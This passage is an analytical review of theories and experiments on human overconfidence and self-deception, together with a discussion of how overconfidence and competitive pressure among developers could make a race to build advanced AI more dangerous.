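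Her basic difficulty is that most studies measure people's expectations but not how they act on them. People who think they are unlikely to be mugged may be avoiding dangerous streets, or may be walking down them because they feel safe. Unless researchers know which, they cannot say how much the optimism helps or harms these people. By contrast, an animal that mistakes a shadow for a predator runs away, so the harm from its mistake is clear.

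Studies of how people act often fit the theory poorly. During an influenza outbreak at a college, unrealistically optimistic students reported weaker intentions to take precautions such as washing their hands. Washing hands takes little effort and influenza is unpleasant, so by the logic of the smoke alarm these students should have overestimated their risk. Jefferson notes that the evidence on health is mixed, since a 1992 study of men with HIV linked optimism to healthier behaviour. Optimism can also increase the losses from failure, as when the founder of a doomed business keeps putting money into it.

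The known influences on optimism have little to do with costs and benefits either. People are more optimistic about avoiding a misfortune when they can picture a typical victim who is unlike them, and less optimistic when they expect to have to justify their predictions. The second finding suggests that they could have made a more realistic estimate all along.

Jefferson's evidence counts more against error management as a general theory of optimism than against the 2011 model, which concerns contests and assumes the link between belief and action. Defenders of error management could also restrict it to the immediate choices our ancestors faced. But Haselton and Nettle apply it to goals as modern as success in college, and the narrower version would need its own evidence.

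### Believing one's own boast

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed a benefit of false belief that a better decision rule cannot provide. He and the psychologist William von Hippel argued that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others. A liar may blush, blink or sound nervous, and has to keep both the truth and the lie in mind, which the economist Alice Solda describes as a mental load. Someone who believes his own boast has no lie to hide or keep track of. A person with an accurate view of his strength and a low threshold for fighting would fight as often as an overconfident person, but would have to lie to seem as strong.

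The 2011 model leaves this benefit out, because rivals in it cannot perceive k. Ramírez and Marshall added it in what they describe as the first formal model of Trivers's theory. Each contestant has one bias in how it sees itself and another in how strong it appears to others. Exaggeration lowers fitness, and so does any gap between the two biases, which represents the strain of conscious lying. When prizes were valuable and perception was poor, the two biases evolved to be nearly equal, so contestants believed roughly what they showed others. The model assumes this strain, so the result shows that self-deception can evolve if lying is hard enough, but only experiments can show how hard it is.

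The bluffing model of Li and colleagues leaves out that strain, so bluffers who know the truth are as convincing as those who don't. Bluffing always evolved to a higher level than overconfidence, and the players who bluffed least disappeared first. Bluffing can therefore spread without false beliefs when nobody can spot a liar, so Trivers's argument depends on people being able to detect lies.

### Experiments on persuasion

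The economists Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested the theory in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), with 688 participants across two experiments. Everyone completed a demanding mental task, and half then learned that they could earn money by convincing other people, in a short face-to-face meeting, that they had done especially well. Before the meeting, all participants reported how well they thought they had done. Those who knew about the money were significantly more overconfident than those who did not. The reports were private, so boasting in them would not have impressed the people at the meeting.

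Schwardmann and van der Weele then tested whether confidence made people more persuasive. They gave participants partly random feedback, so some became more confident by luck, and those participants were more persuasive. This is good evidence that confidence persuades, since luck cannot have made anyone better at the task. It is weaker evidence for self-deception, because encouraging feedback is a legitimate reason to feel confident. The experiment also does not show that people who believe their own false claims are more persuasive than skilled liars, which is the most important comparison for testing Trivers's theory.

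Solda, von Hippel and two colleagues obtained a similar result in *Strategically Delusional* (2020). They paid some participants for judging their own test performance accurately and others for convincing a group that they had done well. Participants who expected to persuade others overestimated themselves more. When they could choose which information to see, they also searched in ways likely to bring good news. The evidence that their extra confidence made them more persuasive was only suggestive.

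A field study supports part of this. In *Self-Persuasion* (2022), Schwardmann, van der Weele and Egon Tripodi studied international debating competitions, where organisers assign speakers to a side at random. Debaters came to see the facts as more favourable to their assigned side. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after debaters had heard opposing arguments for an hour and when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger. But these beliefs were about public issues, and people may find it easier to change their minds about those than about their own strength.

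### Confidence as a deterrent

Persuading an employer is different from frightening off a rival. Gary Charness, Aldo Rustichini and Jeroen van de Ven studied rivals in *Self-Confidence and Strategic Behavior* (2018). Participants took an intelligence test, stated how confident they were of their score, and could then enter a two-person tournament that the higher scorer would win. They were likely to enter when they knew they had stated more confidence than their opponent, and very unlikely to when they had stated less. Men exaggerated their confidence when they stood to gain from keeping an opponent out. Both men and women understated their confidence when they stood to gain from luring an opponent in.

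Stated confidence can therefore deter an opponent, even when the two sides have reason to distrust each other. But a statement meant for an opponent may be a bluff, so the experiment does not show that the men who exaggerated believed their claims. The understatement also suggests that people adjust their claims to the situation, which would be difficult if overconfidence were a fixed trait.

Gannon and Zhang (2020), in *An Evolutionary Justification for Overconfidence*, explain why visible confidence would work even on a rational rival. Suppose two equally strong players compete, the winner gets 6, the loser gets 3, and each loses 2 if they fight. A player who knows they are equally strong expects 2.5 from a fight and 3 from giving way, so he gives way to anyone who is certain to fight. A player who wrongly puts his chance of winning at 90% expects 3.7 from a fight, so he always fights.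 A rational rival who sees this backs down, and the overconfident player gets 6. When two overconfident players meet, they fight and average 2.5 each. With these numbers, their formula implies a stable population in which 75% to 86% of players are confident enough to fight every time.

In this model, a false belief helps a player in a way that a better calculation would not, because it commits him to fighting. Other visible commitments could do the same. A rival would back down just as quickly from someone who knew the odds and enjoyed fighting. The advantage also depends on rivals seeing the player's confidence. When Gannon and Zhang made confidence invisible, rational players did as well as overconfident ones. Overconfidence died out when they made fighting more harmful to players the more they misjudged themselves.

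### When the boast fails

Critics of Trivers's theory argue that the deceiver will eventually be found out, and that the resulting injury or loss of trust could outweigh the gains from the deception. Jessica Kennedy, Cameron Anderson and Don Moore tested whether people lose standing when their overconfidence is exposed (*When Overconfidence Is Revealed to Others*, 2013). In three studies, group members still viewed their overconfident colleagues positively after learning how well those colleagues had really done.

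Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues found a limit to this tolerance in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (2019). Their participants judged possible collaborators and advisers who seemed either overconfident or cautious, and then learned how these people had actually performed. Overconfidence made a better first impression in every case. Once the results were known, participants thought worse of people who had expressed their overconfidence in words than of cautious ones. People who had shown it only in their manner, which is easier to disown than a prediction, kept their advantage unless their manner was clearly tied to a claim that the results disproved. These studies do not measure injury, though, which is a bigger problem than embarrassment for the loser of a fight.

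Dawson and de Meza (2026), in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, argue that people believe confident people, even though overconfidence is common, because confidence is a sign of ability. Overrating oneself leads to bad decisions, but more able people make fewer or less harmful ones, so they risk less by thinking highly of themselves. They also gain more from being noticed, because they can do the job once they have it. Listeners therefore learn something from a confident manner even after they allow for exaggeration. In the University of Bath's *Why evolution made us overconfident*, David de Meza says that listeners do discount people's opinions of themselves, but "unless you are overconfident, you will be underestimated".

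On this theory, self-deception informs others instead of deceiving them, because the harm it does to self-deceivers makes their confidence a reliable sign of ability. Dawson and de Meza add that loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, limits the harm by making people act more cautiously than they talk. The theory requires self-belief to rise with ability, but the size of the overestimate need not, so the theory is consistent with the common finding that unskilled people often fail to recognise their own incompetence. It does require bad decisions to hurt the people who make them. If a leader's followers bear most of the losses, an incompetent leader can be as confident as a capable one without suffering much for it, and followers can infer much less from the leader's confidence.

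## Overconfidence in the race to build advanced AI

If an advanced AI system caused a catastrophe, most of the victims would have had no part in building it. Overconfidence could therefore do unusual harm in an AI race, in which companies or states compete to build such systems first. This worry combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others. Overconfidence might help a developer win. Competition might put the most optimistic developers in the lead even if optimism gives them no advantage. And overconfidence might make the race more dangerous, whoever wins.

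Johnson and Fowler argue that overconfidence helps competitors in general, including firms and states. They do not discuss AI, so applying their model to it is an extrapolation. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome. This could happen even if optimism gave nobody an advantage. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that developers who believe they are safer than their rivals will deploy sooner. Neither paper measures whether developers are overconfident.

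### Does the 2011 model fit?

Johnson and Fowler expect overconfidence when the stakes are high, the technology is new and rivals are untested, and an AI race seems to meet these conditions. Tan assumes that the first developer of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people do, takes almost the whole prize. Rivals know little about each other's best systems, because companies can use these internally before releasing them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of competition between AI firms, includes this delay between internal use and release. In Johnson and Fowler's terms, the benefit/cost ratio r/c is high and the perception error ε is large, which favours a large confidence bias.

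The model's treatment of costs fits AI races less well. In the 2011 model, only the contestants can lose anything, and either can avoid the cost of a fight by conceding. Suppose winning is worth 10 to a developer, but in a contest the developer loses 5 and bystanders lose 500. The developer's own ratio of prize to cost is 2, which favours overconfidence, although the contest destroys about fifty times the value of the prize. Conceding may not protect the developer either, since a rival's unsafe system could still harm it. Caution then loses the advantage that lets it beat overconfidence in the model when the cost of fighting is high.

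The model also compares average payoffs over many contests, and averages are misleading when a loss is final. If a gamble doubles a company's wealth nine times in ten and otherwise destroys the company, then after ten such gambles average wealth is about 357 times its starting level, but any given company has a 65% chance of having been wiped out. In a large population, the survivors would be rich and others would copy them. But if one company's failure destroyed all the others too, there would be no survivors to copy and no later rounds to make up for the loss.

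Developers compete repeatedly for money, staff and customers, and they usually survive losing. Overconfidence could help in those contests, and the people who succeeded in them could then be overconfident when making a decision about a far more dangerous system. Johnson and Fowler suggest something similar about evolution, where a bias that once helped may persist after conflict has become more destructive. For AI this is conjecture, and supporting it would take evidence that the companies now leading were more overconfident than those that fell behind.

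Another difference is that the 2011 model concerns beliefs about strength, whereas the main worry about AI developers is that they overrate the safety of their systems. The two errors can have opposite effects. A developer that overrates its lead may feel able to spend time on safety, while one that overrates its rival may rush. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) gives the example of the Manhattan Project. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the US government to delay while scientists checked. Emery and colleagues think the government pressed on partly because it did not know how far Germany had got, so that pressure came from fear of a strong rival.

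### The most optimistic developer

Competition can favor optimists even if optimism gives them no advantage. When companies bid for an oilfield of unknown size, the highest bidder tends to be the one that most overestimated the oil. Economists call this the winner's curse, and it can occur even when the companies' estimates are right on average.

Suppose five developers each judge how safe it would be to release a certain kind of system, and their errors are independent, unbiased and normally distributed. On average, the most optimistic of the five overestimates safety by about 1.16 standard deviations. With ten developers, the figure is 1.54. This happens even though no developer has a confidence bias. Each one's errors would average out to zero if it judged many systems.

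Nick Bostrom and colleagues described a related problem, the unilateralist's curse, which arises when any one of several parties can take an action that affects them all. An oil company that overbids loses its own money, whereas a developer that wrongly releases a harmful system harms everyone. Suppose the net harm from releasing the system equals one standard deviation of the developers' errors in estimating it. Each developer then has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the release beneficial. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 58% with five developers and 82% with ten.

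These figures hold only if the developers' errors are independent. AI developers read the same research and use similar tests, so they probably share many mistakes. If shared mistakes accounted for three-quarters of the variance, the most optimistic of five developers would exceed the average estimate by only about 0.58 standard deviations. That would weaken the effect of competition but make the developers no safer, since they could all be wrong together. Money, talent and computing power also affect who leads, so the leader need not be the most optimistic. And if some developers' systems are safer than others, the most optimistic developer may be partly right.

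A developer that understood the curse could correct for it by asking why its rivals had held back. Competition makes this harder, since its rivals may have held back only because they lacked a working system.

### Danger without false beliefs

Many models of AI races produce danger even when no one is overconfident. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an influential early model, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. In it, each developer has a capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a developer down, so its performance is x − s. The developer with the highest performance wins, and its system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

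In the extreme case, losing is as bad as a disaster, so the trailing developer will accept almost no safety if that lets it win. The leader can then win only if its safety level, s, is no greater than its lead in capability. If their capabilities are 0.9 and 0.7, the leader can keep s at 0.2 at most, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. A leader that overrated its advantage would choose a higher s than its lead allowed and lose to a rival that kept almost no safety. Overconfidence about strength therefore does not help a developer win this race, although it could still end in disaster for everyone.

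The leader in this example has to know how close its rival is. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that, when rivalry is intense, the danger rises as developers learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Emery and colleagues found that this holds only if a small lead makes victory nearly certain. In their model, luck also affects who wins, as it does in real research. Developers then compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut corners if they learn that they are close together. The more luck matters, the more the first effect outweighs the second, so public knowledge of capabilities often makes the race safer.

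Emery and colleagues also considered disasters caused by the losers' systems. The race became more dangerous as safety depended more on the losers. Losers tend to be trailing developers that cut corners, and every developer has a reason to leave some of the safety work to others.

UChicago Harris (2026) describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which each firm divides its resources between speed and safety, and spends a larger share on speed as more firms enter. The winner's curse also predicts more danger with more developers, so if we found that crowded races are riskier, we could not tell from that whether errors of judgement were to blame.

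In the same model, firms may keep racing even when the expected value of AGI is negative, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part. Tan derives a similar result. Let V be the value of the prize, π the chance that the system is safe, D the harm a catastrophe does to each side, and I the investment needed. If the runner-up gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are:

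First to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a developer compares them. Deploying first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. Suppose V = 100, π = 0.8, D = 400 and I = 10. Deploying first gives an expected loss of 10, but letting the rival do it gives an expected loss of 80. A rational developer that expects its rival to deploy will therefore try to deploy first. If only V changes, deploying first is better than letting the rival do it when V is above 12.5, but it yields an expected profit only when V is above 112.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". Doubling the harm from a catastrophe raises the upper limit to 212.5 and leaves the lower one unchanged.

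### Where overconfidence would matter

Tan's comparison leaves out the possibility that neither side deploys. If that outcome is worth zero to both, then in the same example a developer that trusts its rival to hold back will hold back too, since zero is better than an expected loss of 10. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, describes a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, as a trust dilemma of this kind. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side races whatever it expects.

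Overconfidence about safety can turn the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. The table adds a developer that wrongly believes its own system is 90% safe and correctly believes its rival's is 80% safe.

| Developer's belief about its own system | Expects from deploying first | Expects if the rival deploys first | Expects if neither deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| **80% safe (correct)** | −10 | −80 | 0 |
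| **90% safe (overconfident)** | 40 | −80 | 0 |

The overconfident developer deploys even if it is sure that its rival would hold back, although its true expected payoff is still −10. When accurate developers would have raced anyway, the same error does not change who wants to deploy. Overconfidence about safety therefore does the most harm when developers could otherwise have held back.

Tan thinks that AI developers have passed that point, because the race is under way and each side takes its rival's acceleration for granted. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this describes the United States and China. They find little sign in China's public conduct that it is racing to build superintelligence, and warn that American talk of a race could provoke one.

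Tan does consider developers that think themselves safer than their rivals, and calls their situation the "Saviour's trap". Such a developer has an additional reason to deploy first, worth D(π_self − π_rival), because it believes it is preventing the arrival of a more dangerous system. In the example, this comes to 400 × 0.1 = 40, which exceeds the investment of 10, so the developer would rather go first than second even if the prize were worthless. This incentive grows with the size of the catastrophe the developer fears. Tan links the trap to the unilateralist's curse, but the curse needs only independent errors, not the belief that one's rival is worse, which the trap depends on.

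Tan acknowledges that this belief need not be false, since developers that invest different amounts in safety may really differ in how safe they are. But if two developers each think they are the safer one, at least one is wrong. As evidence that the trap is real, Tan cites public statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI. However, the argument he attributes to Altman is partly about keeping AGI out of authoritarian hands, which is separate from technical safety. Public justifications are also weak evidence of what people privately believe, and they cannot show that anyone has overestimated a system's safety.

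Overconfidence would also affect which remedies work. A developer that expects no accident will not worry much about a penalty for causing one. Tan proposes that developers put up a deposit and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. This penalty would deter even an overconfident developer, because it depends on the certifier's judgement instead of the developer's.

### Trust, warnings and war

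Restraint is difficult even for developers that judge the danger correctly. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster relative to profits want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When they cannot monitor each other well, they enter a war of attrition, each carrying on in the hope that the other will give up. Secret progress makes this worse, because a firm could break an agreement for as long as it kept its newest systems hidden.

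Evidence of danger may not help if rivals distrust it. In *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, published in 2026, two laboratories receive private warnings and decide whether to share them and whether to begin a costly safety project. A laboratory that fears losing its position may demand so much evidence that even a compelling warning doesn't lead it to act. Sharing only the most alarming evidence can make matters worse, because the rival suspects exaggeration. Warnings are most credible when the rival is close to being able to check them itself. German leaders had a similar reason to discount Russia's warning in July 1914. Neither they nor the laboratories need to be overconfident to discount a warning.

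Rendall and colleagues discuss war itself, but they do not draw on Dominic Johnson's work or the wider literature on overconfidence. (The Johnson they cite is James Johnson, who writes about AI and nuclear weapons.) They argue that AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, so the United States and China might judge the balance of power differently and both expect to win. This mutual optimism, for which they cite Fearon, arises from poor information. Positive illusions could make it worse, but their argument does not depend on them.

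### An experimental race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave under this kind of pressure. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or each got 50 if they tied. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

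The main analysis covered 338 participants in 172 pairs. From the second round on, they chose unsafe development 58% of the time. The rate was 64% in the group with a 10% maximum and 56% in each of the other two groups.

With a 90% maximum, this much risk-taking was collectively disastrous. Over nine rounds, the expected length of a race, two players who always chose safe development would earn 59 points each, while two who always chose unsafe development could expect about 7. But a player whose rival always played safe could expect about 99 points by playing unsafe once, which was enough to win. Players could therefore be tempted to take the risk even if they judged the odds correctly.

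Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. Unsafe choices were no less common with a 90% maximum than with 60%, and participants' willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict their behaviour in the race. The clearest pattern the researchers found when they then looked for others was that players responded to each other. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe choice as after a safe one.

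The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. Players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development if both players had just chosen safe development. This result was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for first-round choices, and then only narrowly (p = 0.048). In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe development. This may be because unsafe choices had put them ahead, which would make any effect of falling behind harder to detect.

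Players could see both sides' progress and the risk they had built up, so they were unlikely to misjudge either. Their behaviour supports the view that competition can produce danger without overconfidence. However, the experiment did not measure confidence, so it cannot show whether overconfident players took more risks. It also differed from a race towards a shared catastrophe, because a setback hurt only the player who suffered it.

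### Overconfident or merely wrong?

People often call AI developers overconfident when they mean only that the developers are wrong. A company that expects early AI systems to solve the safety problems of later ones may be mistaken without generally overrating itself. Another company may put off precautions because it thinks nobody can predict what future systems will be like, in which case it has too little confidence in forecasts. Both companies might make the same decisions even if everyone in the industry became a little less sure of everything.

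A bias toward overconfidence and a mistaken theory of how AI systems behave would need different remedies. The officials in Friedman's study became better calibrated after two minutes of reading about other people's errors, but such training would not correct a mistaken theory. To tell the two problems apart, researchers would need many forecasts that developers made before they knew the results, such as forecasts of how often a new system would break its safety rules. They would need these from developers that held back as well as from those that went ahead, because the winner's curse alone could make the leaders look overconfident even if no developer had a bias.
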